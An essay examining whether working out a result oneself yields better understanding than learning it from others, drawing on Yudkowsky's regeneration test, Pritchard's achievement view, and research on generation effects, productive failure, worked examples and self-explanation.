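In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposes a test of present ability, which is whether you could regenerate something you know if it vanished from your mind. The idea comes from Drew McDermott's criticism of early AI programs. A programmer would store "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels and feel that the program knew something about happiness. McDermott suggested replacing a label with a meaningless one such as G1073 and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to people. Someone who believes that light is waves because a physicist said so might have been just as satisfied to hear that light is made of little curvy things. If they forget what the physicist said, they can get it back only by asking a physicist again.

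The test becomes stricter the more knowledge you imagine losing. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it. He is less sure he would notice the theorem if he lost that too, though he thinks he could find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 if someone told him it could be calculated. The test would be stricter still if he also lost the idea of proof, which somebody once had to invent.

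Yudkowsky cares about this because you can alter knowledge that you can regenerate. When you hold the source of a thought, he writes, "that thought can change along with you". A shepherd, for example, drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who has only memorised the routine won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident. The apprentice also won't realise, on seeing a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, that the plant could do part of the counting.

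The shepherd's bucket is a good argument against learning by rote, but not against learning from explanations. An apprentice who is told that the bucket should contain one pebble for every sheep still out can take out the extra pebble, and may see a use for the plant, without having invented anything. Yudkowsky allows for this, since his advice about a thought that came from outside is to "make sure it comes from inside as well". The test therefore doesn't support the strong claim, because a person can pass it after learning the thought from somebody else.

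Readers who replied to *Truly Part Of You* raised several difficulties with the test. One of them, Doug_S., pointed out that you can't work out the word for "desk" in a foreign language from other things you know. This difficulty matters less for results than for bare facts, because a result comes with reasons. But many scientific results rest on measurements that you can only look up or take again.

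Another reader, Nominull, memorises as little as possible and derives the rest when needed. Such knowledge is already heavily compressed, so losing a few pieces at random would soon make it unrecoverable. For example, the distance between two towns is the same in both directions, so someone who memorises a whole table of distances and notices this can restore a lost entry from its twin. Someone who uses this to memorise only half the table understands the pattern equally well, but can't restore a lost entry and so fails the test. A third reader doubted that compression could go very far without cutting the connections that make up deep knowledge. That seems a fair limit on the objection, but it doesn't remove it.

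Deriving a result each time you need it is also slower than remembering it. Bob_Bane never memorised the nine times table because he noticed as a child that 9 × 8 is 70 + 2, 9 × 7 is 60 + 3, and so on. He is still slightly slower with nines than with other numbers, and no longer thinks skipping the memorisation was worthwhile.

Regenerating knowledge also requires some knowledge to start from. Czynski doubts that anyone could recover the notion of proof from nothing, since nobody ever produced it from nothing. Euclid built on earlier arguments that we would now reject as proofs. The useful question is therefore how much a person could recover after losing a given amount of knowledge.

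The most awkward objection to making the test a requirement for understanding comes from giambolvoe, who learned mathematics from algebra to calculus out of textbooks. Giambolvoe tried to understand every proof and found this was enough to solve the problems, but almost every new proof seemed impossible to have come up with alone. If this is accurate, giambolvoe has most of the abilities on Hills's list and would fail all but the shallowest deletions. Passing the test isn't quite enough for understanding either. Another reader could derive theorems but didn't feel they understood one until they had worked through cases where it applied and cases where it didn't.

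### Degrees of understanding

*Understanding your understanding*, a later post on the same forum, makes the test the highest level of a scale of understanding. At Level 0 you have only a label. You say that a racing car sounds higher as it approaches because of "the Doppler effect", but you would be no more surprised if it sounded lower. At Level 1 you have a formula or other method that predicts correctly, but you can't connect it to anything else you know. At Level 2 you see the connections. You understand that the car partly catches up with its own sound waves, which bunches them together, so more of them reach you each second. At Level 3 you could forget the formula and work it out again.

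You could work it out again by supposing that sound travels at 340 metres a second, the car travels at 34, and the engine gives out 450 waves a second. After one second the first wave has gone 340 metres and the car has followed it for 34, so 450 waves are packed into 306 metres. They still travel at 340 metres a second, so 500 of them reach you every second. When the car drives away, the same 450 waves are spread over 374 metres, and only about 409 reach you each second.

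Even at Level 3 on the scale, you may have first learned the model from someone else. But the scale's author also says that if people have merely told you the connections, you are at Level 2, and that Level 3 means you could discover them with no hints. That is a very high bar. One commenter considered general relativity. To be at Level 3, you would have to start from the conflict between gravity and special relativity and reach curved space-time as the natural next thought, without trying every path. Many people in the 1910s had the data and the scientific method, but only one of them got there. Many of today's physicists understand general relativity very well, though they have hardly shown that they could do the same. So Level 3 may be worth aiming at, but understanding can't require it.

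People also can't really delete a memory to see what they could reconstruct. A commenter who had spent an afternoon tutoring a teenager in algebra suggested guiding someone else through constructing the idea instead. "Find the common factor" had seemed like a single step to the commenter until the teenager couldn't see it and needed it broken up. Guiding someone in this way would also reveal gaps in the tutor's own understanding.

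### Two people with the same abilities

Suppose Ana finds a proof and Ben learns it from her lectures. Ben then practises until he can do everything with the result that Ana can. They explain it equally well, solve the same altered problems at the same speed, and would be equally likely to recover the proof if they both forgot it. Does Ana understand the theorem better than Ben?

If understanding consists of abilities, Ana can't understand the theorem better than Ben, because she has no ability that he lacks. Philosophers who, like Hazlett, take the abilities to be effects of understanding could say that she does, but they would have to explain what this extra understanding is when it makes no difference to what she can do. Suppose that years later neither of them can remember who found the proof, and Ben comes to believe that he did. An old notebook then shows that Ana found it. Ben owes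 her an apology, and textbooks may have to change the name on the theorem, but he has no reason to take back anything he has said about why the theorem holds.

A defender of derivation may object that no such pair could exist, because Ana spent months on approaches that failed and knows what goes wrong with them, while lectures usually leave that out. That may well be true of most lectures. But then Ana can answer questions that Ben can't, so the two don't have the same abilities. Ben could catch up if Ana told him about the failures. The objection is about how often teaching leaves such gaps, so it is an argument for the causal claim that deriving a result usually produces more understanding than the alternatives.

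Ana's history can still be useful evidence. An employer who knows only that Ana derived the theorem and Ben went to lectures on it should expect Ana to do better on a changed problem, because many people go to lectures and learn very little. Once the employer has watched them both solve the changed problem, the history adds much less.

### Knowing that there is an answer

In the thought experiment we can stipulate that Ben could find the proof again, but it is hard to tell whether a real person could. *Understanding your understanding* warns of hindsight bias, in which you think you would have made an inference earlier only because you now know where it leads.

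One of Yudkowsky's readers, Bob, ran into this problem when his daughter asked him how to solve a polynomial equation. He had forgotten the algebra, started from scratch, and arrived at the quadratic formula without realising where he was heading. He couldn't tell how far faint memories had guided him. To derive the formula, you divide ax² + bx + c = 0 by a and move the constant across to get x² + (b/a)x = −c/a. Adding b²/4a² to both sides turns the left side into (x + b/2a)², and then you take square roots and simplify. Nearly all the difficulty is in thinking of adding b²/4a², so even a faint memory of that step could have helped Bob a lot. Another reader said theiderivation isn't too hard if you remember that you can get the formula by completing the square, but that is the one idea a beginner would have to find.

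Even someone who has forgotten the method may remember that the problem has a neat solution. That is a substantial hint, because it gives them a reason to keep going after the first hour. The first person to solve a problem has no such assurance, and may not even have a well-formed question. Yudkowsky gets the same hint in his triangle example, because someone tells him that the longest side can be calculated.

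So we should be suspicious if Ben says he could have found the theorem himself, and equally suspicious if Ana says she could find it again, since by now she has seen the answer too. But Ana once found it without knowing it was there. This is good evidence that she can do research, and Ben couldn't give us the same evidence by reconstructing any number of known proofs. It doesn't show that finding the theorem gave her the ability, as the causal claim would need, or that Ben fails to understand the theorem. It does help the value claim, that deriving a result is valuable apart from any understanding it brings, because Ana did something harder than Ben did.

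### Who deserves the credit

The best argument that having derived a result matters in itself comes from Pritchard's view that understanding is always an achievement. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, written with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock, he counts a success as an achievement only if you owe it to your own ability. It must also involve a significant obstacle or significant skill, since otherwise picking up a mug of tea would count. Pritchard thinks that if you could reach a goal either through an achievement or without one, with no practical difference, you would prefer the achievement and be right to. He concludes that achievements are valuable for their own sake.

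Credit for a success depends on how it came about. In one of Pritchard's examples, a novice archer hits the target while an expert steadies his arm and corrects his aim. The expert deserves most of the credit, so the novice has achieved little. Ben may seem to be like the novice, and Ana like the expert. If understanding has to be an achievement, and the achievement is Ana's, then Ben doesn't understand.

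But Pritchard can't mean this. In his own example, you understand why your house burned down because a fire officer told you. You differ from someone who can't see how wiring could start a fire only in having some background knowledge, and you can have that without having found the cause. The novice archer, whose arm someone else holds, is a poor model for Ben in any case, since Ben can now derive the result without help.

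In *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Carter and Gordon use the example of an unplugged tumble-dryer against Pritchard, and it casts doubt on whether all understanding is an achievement. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, adds a gardener whose son tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. The gardener now understands why the lettuces are failing, but most of the credit belongs to his son. Pritchard could reply that people exercise significant skill even in these cases, but then it is hard to say why picking up the tea doesn't also involve significant skill.

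Whiting's deeper objection would stand even if reaching understanding were always an achievement. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but sitting on the summit isn't, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Similarly, an achievement could explain why it is good to come to understand something, but not why it is good to understand it. Both can be valuable for separate reasons, just as graduating with a first-class degree may be a triumph over great obstacles, while being a graduate is useful for getting a job.

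This objection doesn't refute the value claim either, because deriving is something a person does, not a state they end up in. If achievements are valuable for their own sake, which Whiting grants without argument, then Ana did something valuable in finding the proof, even if Ben now understands it just as well. That is a reason to admire her and perhaps to try the next problem before looking up the answer. The reason to try first isn't decisive, since Pritchard's choice leaves out practical drawbacks, and finding a proof can take years longer than reading it. People can also deserve credit without deriving a result. Someone who spends a year mastering another person's difficult proof has overcome an obstacle too, and may have achieved more than someone who found an easy proof in ten minutes.

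## What working out a result does for the learner

Ben was shown the result and caught up with Ana, who had derived it. If the causal claim is right, that rarely happens. Few learners manage to derive anything in a classroom, so psychologists have mostly tested smaller steps involved in deriving, such as producing an answer instead of reading it, recalling a text instead of rereading it, and attempting a problem before anyone explains how to solve it.

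### Producing and recalling

People remember things better if they produce them. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave students a rule, a word and the first letter of another word. Given the rule "synonym", the word "rapid" and the letter "f", a student would say "fast". Other students read both words aloud. Nearly everyone produced the intended words, so both groups had the same words to remember. In the first of five experiments, 24 students went through 100 of these word pairs and then tried to pick out the second words from among new ones. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. In the last experiment, which used rhymes, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

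*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments of this kind. On average, people remembered about 58% of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. The gap was twice as wide for numbers, at 60% against 39%, and disappeared for made-up words. Hard tasks gave no greater advantage than easy ones in the experiments that compared them. This is some evidence against the view that struggle is what makes deriving a result worthwhile, although solving a hard anagram is very different from spending a month on a proof.

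A pupil who works out that each border of the square needs 2n + 1 dots will probably remember it better than one who reads it. But the generation effect is about memory, and people can remember a formula without seeing why it holds. Slamecka and Graf also considered the possibility that someone who says "fast" "neither learns nor creates anything new", but only retrieves a word they already knew. Someone who derives a theorem does learn something new, so the experiments may be weak evidence about deriving.

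Recalling something you have already studied also improves memory. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked 120 undergraduates to read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down what they could remember of the other, without any feedback. Five minutes later, students remembered 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had recalled. After two days, students remembered more of the recalled passage, 68% against 54%, and after a week the figures were 56% and 42%.

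In a second experiment, some students spent four periods reading a passage, while others read it for one period and spent three trying to recall it. A week later, those who only read remembered 40% of the passage and those who practiced recall remembered 61%, even though the first group had read it about fourteen times and the second only three or four. The first group had also been more confident that they would remember it.

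These students had already seen the passage, so they were reconstructing its content rather than deriving it. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) compared retrieval with generation. People studied a list of words and then saw fragments of them. Some completed each fragment with the first word that came to mind, while others used it to recall a word from the list. The second group remembered more of the words later. So Ben can get much of this benefit by closing his notes and writing out Ana's proof from memory. Whether he can then solve a changed problem is less certain. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) cites research by Pan and Rickard suggesting that practice at recall helps with a new task only when the task calls for the same relation or principle.

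### Inventing before being taught

Trying to work out a result might also prepare the learner for a later explanation. In 1998 Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford tested this with university students who were learning about memory. One group looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments and then heard a lecture. Another group summarised a text about the same experiments before the lecture, and a third looked for patterns twice but had no lecture. The first group was later best at predicting the outcome of a new experiment. The lecture mainly helped students who had first looked for patterns in the data.

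An ordinary test can miss this kind of preparation. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* distinguishes "transferring out" of a situation, as when a student uses earlier lessons to solve a new problem without help, from "transferring in" to one, as when earlier work helps a student get more from a new lesson. Only a test that includes something to learn from will detect transferring in.

Schwartz and Martin built such a test in 2004 for ninth-grade pupils studying statistics. Some pupils tried to invent a way to compare performances on different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump. Others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. Half of each group then had a worked example, a problem shown with its full solution, in their test. Among pupils who had the example, the inventors did better on a later problem than those who had practised the taught method, but among pupils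 without it, they did no better. Inventing had made pupils better at learning from somebody else's solution, though it had not taught them how to solve the problem. A second study, in which ordinary classroom teachers ran the lessons, got the same results.

Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) warn in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* that telling pupils the concepts and procedures first can hinder learning. When they taught adolescents about density, pupils who heard the explanation first and then practised on a set of cases learned less about the structure the cases shared than pupils who had tried to invent a measure from the same cases. A pupil who already has a formula can put numbers into it without looking at what the cases have in common.

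### Three strikers and no formula

Manu Kapur, who has done the most to develop this approach, calls his version productive failure. Pupils first try to solve a problem that requires a concept they haven't learned, and a teacher then explains the concept. Failure here means only that they don't find the standard solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) includes the problem he has used most often, in which three football managers want to hire the most consistent of three strikers. Pupils see each striker's goals for every year from 1988 to 2007 and have to invent a formula for consistency.

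The standard answer is the standard deviation. You take the difference between each year's goals and the player's average, square these differences, average the squares and take the square root. Kapur chose the numbers so that simpler measures wouldn't settle the matter, as these calculations from the pupils' data show:

| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals a year | 14 | 14 | 14 |
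| Best year minus worst year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly changes added up, keeping plus and minus signs | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Yearly changes added up, ignoring signs | 84 | 54 | 91 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Of the strikers, Backhand is the most consistent. A pupil who adds up the yearly changes and keeps the signs gets 0 for Arwen, which would mean he was perfectly consistent, because his rises and falls cancel out. Ignoring the signs fixes this and puts the strikers in the right order. But the new measure has a less obvious fault, which is that it depends on the order of the totals. If Arwen had scored the same twenty totals in ascending order, his yearly changes would add up to only 10, although his goals would be just as spread out.

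Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, tried productive failure with 74 boys aged 14 and 15 in Singapore. The boys were in two classes with the same teacher, and none knew what standard deviation was. Each class spent four 55-minute periods on it.

In one class, the teacher explained the formula, worked through several problems and pointed out common mistakes. The boys then solved more problems in groups of three and had homework. In the other class, the boys spent the first two periods working on the strikers problem in groups of three, without help. The teacher used the remaining two periods to compare their solutions and explain the standard solution. These boys solved fewer problems overall and had no homework.

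The groups that tried first each came up with about seven solutions. They used averages, graphs, counts of how often a striker scored exactly his average, and various sums of differences, but no group found the standard deviation. The boys in the other class, who had learned the formula, all applied it to the strikers correctly. At that point, the second class would have seemed to be learning more.

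On the final test, both classes scored 8.7 out of 10 on calculating a standard deviation. The boys who had tried first scored higher than the other class on comparing sets of data (7.4 against 6.0) and on judging faulty measures, including one that depended on the order of the data (6.1 against 3.0).

The boys who had tried first had made faulty measures themselves and heard the teacher compare them, while the others had worked only with the correct formula. The largest difference was therefore on a task that only one class had practised. The design also can't separate the effect of the method from other differences between the two classes.

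### Whether the attempt itself matters

Kapur and Bielaczyc saw that exposure to faulty solutions might explain their result, so they ran a second experiment with 54 boys. One class tried to solve the strikers problem as before. The other spent the same two periods evaluating and ranking seven solutions by earlier pupils, which the researchers had rewritten for clarity. Both classes then had the same lesson. The boys who had produced their own solutions scored higher on judging faulty measures (4.8 against 3.4) and on adding numbers to a set without changing its average or standard deviation (7.5 against 5.1). The classes did about equally well on calculating standard deviations and comparing data.

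A third experiment tested whether a teacher could replace the attempts by explaining what they would have revealed. In the class that received instruction first, the teacher explained ten important features of the standard deviation, such as why the differences must be made positive and why they must be measured from a fixed point. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) reports that the pupils who had attempted the problem still did better on conceptual questions, but no better on transfer questions, which required using what they had learned to solve a different kind of problem.

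These experiments also compared one class with another. Kapur's later experiment, in which pupils worked alone and were randomly assigned to groups, is better evidence. Pupils who generated their own solutions learned the most, followed by those who evaluated other people's solutions and then those who started with instruction. So producing a solution, even a wrong one, seems to help pupils learn in a way that seeing one doesn't.

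In a separate study, Kapur gave some pupils hints and questions while they worked on the problem, and they did worse than pupils who had no help and not significantly better than those who had instruction first. Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel ran a similar comparison and found that guided pupils produced better solutions than unguided ones but learned no more from the lesson that followed. If the benefit came from getting close to the right answer, the guided pupils should have learned more.

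Kapur also reports that pupils who produced more solutions did better on the final test. That alone doesn't show that producing more solutions helped, because more diligent pupils might both produce more solutions and score higher. In three schools, he found that pupils differed greatly in mathematical ability but less in how many solutions they could produce. This makes ability a less likely explanation for the better scores, but doesn't rule out diligence.

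### How large the effect is

Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis, which Kapur and Roll summarise, pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Learners who tried a problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than learners who had instruction first. This would put the average learner who tried first at about the 64th percentile of the instruction-first group. The two groups were practically equal at carrying out procedures.

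The effect reached 0.58 when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. It was larger when learners worked in groups, when they produced several solutions, and when the teacher discussed these solutions and built the lesson on them. It was also larger for older pupils. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when instruction came first, as did learners of general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to use the method for only three to five important ideas in a semester, and not for routine procedures.

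They also say that an effect of 0.58 is about three times what a good teacher achieves in a year. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Kapur tested pupils on one concept straight after they had studied it, whereas estimates of what teachers achieve usually come from broad tests at the end of a school year.

Sinha and Kapur found their studies by looking for papers that cited Kapur's own work, and about three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics. In roughly half of the comparisons, whole classes took part and the two groups' lessons differed in more than their order. For example, when pupils tried the problems first, teachers could build the later lesson on their attempts, but few of the classes that had instruction first got a lesson that compared different solutions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better lessons. The effect was somewhat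 smaller in the comparisons that changed only the order, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An attempt to correct for unpublished studies raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.87, although one would expect such a correction to lower it. The method uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

Other researchers, including Loibl and Rummel in Germany, have also found benefits from trying first. But FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only one repeat of one of Kapur's earliest studies. That repeat succeeded, but Kapur ran it himself.

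### When instruction works better

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark wrote in 2006 that people learning something new "should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it". They argued that searching for a solution uses up a beginner's limited working memory and leaves little for learning. They could point to experiments such as David Klahr and Milena Nigam's, in which children learned to test the effect of one thing at a time by keeping everything else the same. Children whose teacher explained this did better than children who experimented without an explanation.

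Kapur answers that this shows only that children need instruction at some point. The children who explored never got an explanation, whereas pupils in productive failure do. The reply is fair, but it implies that an attempt without a lesson usually isn't enough, which weakens the case for having learners derive results for themselves.

Other critics have answered Kapur's objection by giving both groups an explanation. Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller taught primary-school pupils about the energy efficiency of light bulbs. Those who had the explanation before the problems did better on similar problems than those who had it afterwards. The critics expect this result when a beginner must keep many parts of a task in mind at once. The strikers problem is different, because pupils can try out an average or draw a graph without first understanding everything else.

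Learners may also find it harder to notice their mistakes with the general skills that Klahr studied. A pupil who designs a bad formula for consistency can often see that it gives a silly answer. But children trying to make a ball roll as far as possible may change the slope and the surface together, watch the ball go further and conclude that they have succeeded. They have reached their goal without finding out which change made the difference, and they cannot see from the result that they missed this.

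Studying a worked solution can also prepare people for a lesson better than trying to invent one. TIE, a magazine for international schools, describes research in which some learners tried to invent a solution before instruction and others studied a worked one. Those who studied the worked solution generally learned more, and learners who failed to invent an appropriate solution learned less than those who succeeded. The researchers suggest that some of the inventors may have kept to their original ideas during the lesson. This conflicts with Kapur's finding that pupils whose attempts all failed still gained from them. But Kapur's teachers discussed pupils' attempts and explained what was wrong with them, which should make it harder to keep a bad idea.

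### What a failed attempt could supply

Attempting a problem can make learners aware of a gap in what they know. A pupil who hears the formula for the standard deviation before trying the problem may not notice that it answers a question. One who has spent an hour on the strikers knows that the average doesn't distinguish them, and can listen for a measure that does. In a 2003 study of physics tutoring, Kurt VanLehn and colleagues found that students tended to learn a principle when they had got stuck and rarely learned it otherwise, even when the tutor explained it. Getting stuck may not have caused the learning, but if it did, that would be why the same explanation helps some students more than others.

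An attempt can also show why other routes fail. A pupil who kept the signs of the differences and got 0 for Arwen has a reason to square them, while another pupil may find the squaring arbitrary. Knowing that reason is part of understanding the formula, which fits the finding that pupils who tried first gained most on questions about faulty measures. Ana's months of failed approaches could have taught her the same kind of thing about her theorem. But the pupils also had a teacher to compare their attempts and explain the faults, and a researcher working alone may never learn why a route failed.

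Working out a result may also give learners practice in recovering from errors. Some groups in Kapur and Bielaczyc's experiment noticed that positive and negative differences cancelled out, and dealt with this by ignoring the signs. People often make progress on a problem this way, and watching a teacher write out a correct solution gives no practice in it. This benefit is plausible, but the final tests covered the standard deviation and didn't measure how well pupils could get themselves unstuck on a new problem.

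People can get all of these benefits without finding the answer, and most of the pupils in these studies never found it. The experiments therefore support attempting a problem before someone explains it, which is much less demanding than deriving the solution. They don't show what the few who succeed gain from finding the solution themselves. Testing that would require comparing people who found a solution with equally able people who came close and then had it explained to them.

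Trying first also takes time. Students in Kapur's experiments spent half of the lesson time on attempts that failed, and learners don't always think they have that time. Feng and colleagues studied pupils in China who used an AI tutor while preparing for the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school. Under time pressure, the pupils understandably resisted dialogues that made them reason before they could see the answer. Many looked at the answer first and used it to decide whether they needed to read the explanation. The field trial had only twelve participants.

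The problem also has to make a partial attempt worthwhile. Kapur and Roll say a suitable task should let learners make gradual progress rather than depend on a sudden insight. Adding up the odd numbers meets this condition because a pupil can make a table, spot the squares and come to the lesson with a guess that needs explaining. The quadratic formula is less suitable, because a pupil who doesn't think of completing the square may have little to show after an hour.

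## What studying someone else's solution does for the learner

A pupil who spends an hour failing to think of completing the square could have spent it studying a solution that uses the idea. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reprints a typical worked example. A box contains three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. What is the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one? The first ball is red with probability 3/5. Four balls are then left, two of them white, so the second ball is white with probability 2/4. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 3/10. A reader who sees why the denominator changed from 5 to 4 can also work out that it would have stayed 5 if the first ball had gone back into the box, making the answer 6/25.

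Psychologists usually compare people who study such examples with people who practise a method they have already been taught, not with people who derive a result. But practising a method, like deriving a result, still requires searching for the next step, and Kirschner, Sweller and Clark think this search gets in a beginner's way.

### The cost of searching

Their argument comes from cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can keep only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, and only for a few seconds. They have much less trouble with familiar patterns, called schemas, because they can retrieve each one from long-term memory as a single item. On this theory, people become good at algebra largely by acquiring schemas.

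Suppose a beginner has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. She looks for a move that will remove b or c, while also remembering her goal, the current equation and the moves she has already rejected. She may get to a = cd − b without noticing that c divides everything on the left, so it is easiest to remove c first. If she had read the two-line solution instead, she could have given that point her full attention.

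*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) reports five experiments. The first found that more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. The other four compared students who studied worked examples with students who solved the same kind of problem. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and the students who studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which accounted for differences in study time, they took about half as long on the test and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper.

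These gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples, and disappeared with even a small change to that structure. For example, someone who had learned to "multiply by c, then subtract b" would get a/c + b = d wrong, because the answer there is c(d − b), not cd − b. The examples taught students a procedure quickly but did not make them better at adapting it. Students who had searched for their own solutions had no advantage on the altered problems either, which counts against the view that searching makes knowledge flexible.

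### Better examples and better-supported solvers

Later researchers chose their examples more carefully and had more success with altered problems. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Reed and Cheryl Bolstad on problems about people who work at different rates. Students who studied one simple example and one complex one did better than students who studied only one of the two, even when it came with written instructions, and could also solve problems that matched neither example. Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer gave technical-school students six geometry problems, either to solve or to study with solutions. Those who studied the solutions did better on a final test that required combining the steps in new ways. Mixing two kinds of problem also helped them more than it helped the students who had to find the solutions themselves.

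Poorly laid-out examples can also leave students worse off than if they had solved the problems themselves. Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller gave students geometry solutions that separated the diagram from the text. Matching the two took so much effort that the students gained nothing over those who solved the problems, and they were slower on the test. When the researchers moved the text into the diagram, studying solutions was again more effective than solving problems.

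*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies of learners from primary school to university. On average, worked examples raised scores by 0.48 standard deviations, which would put the average learner who had them at about the 68th percentile of those who did not.

This comparison may overstate the benefit of examples if the other learners had no help. *The worked-example effect: Not an artefact of lousy control conditions* describes two experiments with a tougher comparison. Some students solved problems with the Cognitive Tutor, a program that gives hints and feedback, while others used a version that included worked examples and gradually left out more of the steps. In the first experiment, the students with examples acquired about the same skill and conceptual understanding in less time, and in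 the second, students with examples were again more efficient. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) also compared examples with the Cognitive Tutor. Their algebra students did equally well either way, both on a test soon afterwards and on a later one that included transfer problems, but those without examples took longer to learn. So when solvers have good help, examples mainly save time. That still counts against the causal claim, since the solvers did more of the work themselves and understood no more.

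In most of these experiments, the people who studied examples also solved problems. A typical lesson alternates solved problems with similar ones for the learner to solve. Gregory Trafton and Brian Reiser found that learners of the programming language LISP did better when each example came just before a similar problem than when all six examples came first. Scott Young, who writes about learning, gives similar advice on using AI in a July 2026 essay. He recommends trying a problem alone, getting a worked solution if you fail, and then solving another problem of the same type without help. Young once strongly advocated hard problem solving, but now thinks getting help is often faster than floundering.

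This evidence is also limited because most of it concerns problems with a reliable procedure. *Using worked examples for ill structured learning content* (Renkl, 2023) distinguishes these from problems for which there are only rules of thumb. Finding a proof is usually the second kind of problem. An example could still help a student learn to find proofs, but it would have to include how the author decided what to try, which textbook proofs seldom do.

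### When examples stop helping

Worked examples help beginners most. As learners improve, the advantage shrinks, and eventually they learn more from solving problems themselves. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, and *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research on it going back to the mid-1990s. According to cognitive load theory, worked examples help beginners by saving their attention. But someone who already has a schema for (a + b)/c = d doesn't need the two lines of the solution, and wastes attention reading them and matching them to what they know.

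Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, who combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners. Beginners did about half a standard deviation better with more support, while learners who already knew a lot did better with less.

If this is right, the causal claim is false for beginners and may be true for people who know more. The more knowledgeable learners in such studies are mostly students further through a course, so applying the result to professional mathematicians takes some guesswork. Ana might well learn more from trying to prove a lemma in her own field than from reading the proof. But she would be a beginner in a field she had never studied, and should probably read some proofs there before trying to find her own.

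Solving problems also builds speed, which has little to do with understanding. Atkinson and colleagues describe a theory in which people learn a skill by first copying examples, then following rules they can state, and finally practising until the skill is fast and automatic. Examples help most in the early stages, and only practice brings speed. A student who solves fifty equations to get faster may already have understood how to solve them after the first five.

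### Explaining the steps to yourself

Two people can study the same solution and learn very different things from it. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students who had never taken a college physics course think aloud while studying three worked examples on Newton's laws. In one example, a block hangs by a string from a knot, and two other strings hold the knot up at different angles. The textbook solution balances the forces on the knot without explaining why it uses the knot rather than the block. It uses the knot because all three strings meet there. Balancing the forces on the block would give only the tension in the string directly above it.

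The students then solved twelve problems modelled on the examples and seven from the end of the textbook chapter. One of the twelve replaced the hanging block with a balloon pulling upwards against three ropes. Chi and colleagues divided the students into a more successful half, who averaged 82% on the twelve problems, and a less successful half, who averaged 46%. On the chapter problems, which were less like the examples, the averages were 68% and 30%.

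While studying the examples, the more successful students explained a point of physics about 16 times per example, and the others about four times. These comments are called self-explanations because the students were working out for themselves why a step followed. The more successful students drew on Newton's laws in about five explanations per example, and the others in fewer than one. One solution gives the equation T − mg = ma for a block on a string that runs over a pulley. One of the less successful students commented that "the acceleration is due to gravity", overlooking the pull of the string. One of the more successful students described adding the forces together and "seeing if there is anything left over", which is what the equation means.

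The successful students had not started with a better grasp of the theory. When asked to state Newton's laws before they saw the examples, both groups averaged 5.5 of the 12 points that Chi and colleagues were looking for. But the study compared only four students with four others, and the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores. The more successful students also spent 13 minutes on each example, while the others spent about seven. Perhaps some students were keener or more able, and so both explained more and solved more.

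In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), fourteen eighth-grade pupils read 101 sentences about the circulation of the blood and were asked to explain each one as they went. Ten other pupils read the passage twice. One sentence is about the septum, which divides the heart lengthwise. The next adds that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. One pupil remarked that the septum must be like a wall, so that the blood "doesn't get mixed up". The passage doesn't mention this, but a pupil who has worked it out can answer a test question about why a hole in the septum would make the body worse at distributing oxygen.

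The pupils who explained the sentences improved by 32 percentage points between the first test and the last, and the others by 22. On the harder questions, which required going beyond the passage, the pupils who explained gained about 23 points and the others about 13. Among the pupils asked to explain, those who explained the most all ended up with a correct picture of the circulation.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness. The researchers intended both groups to spend about the same time on the passage, but the explainers took just over two hours on average and the others just over one. The researchers also stopped the explainers at 22 points to ask what a part of the system was for, which may have shown them what to think about.

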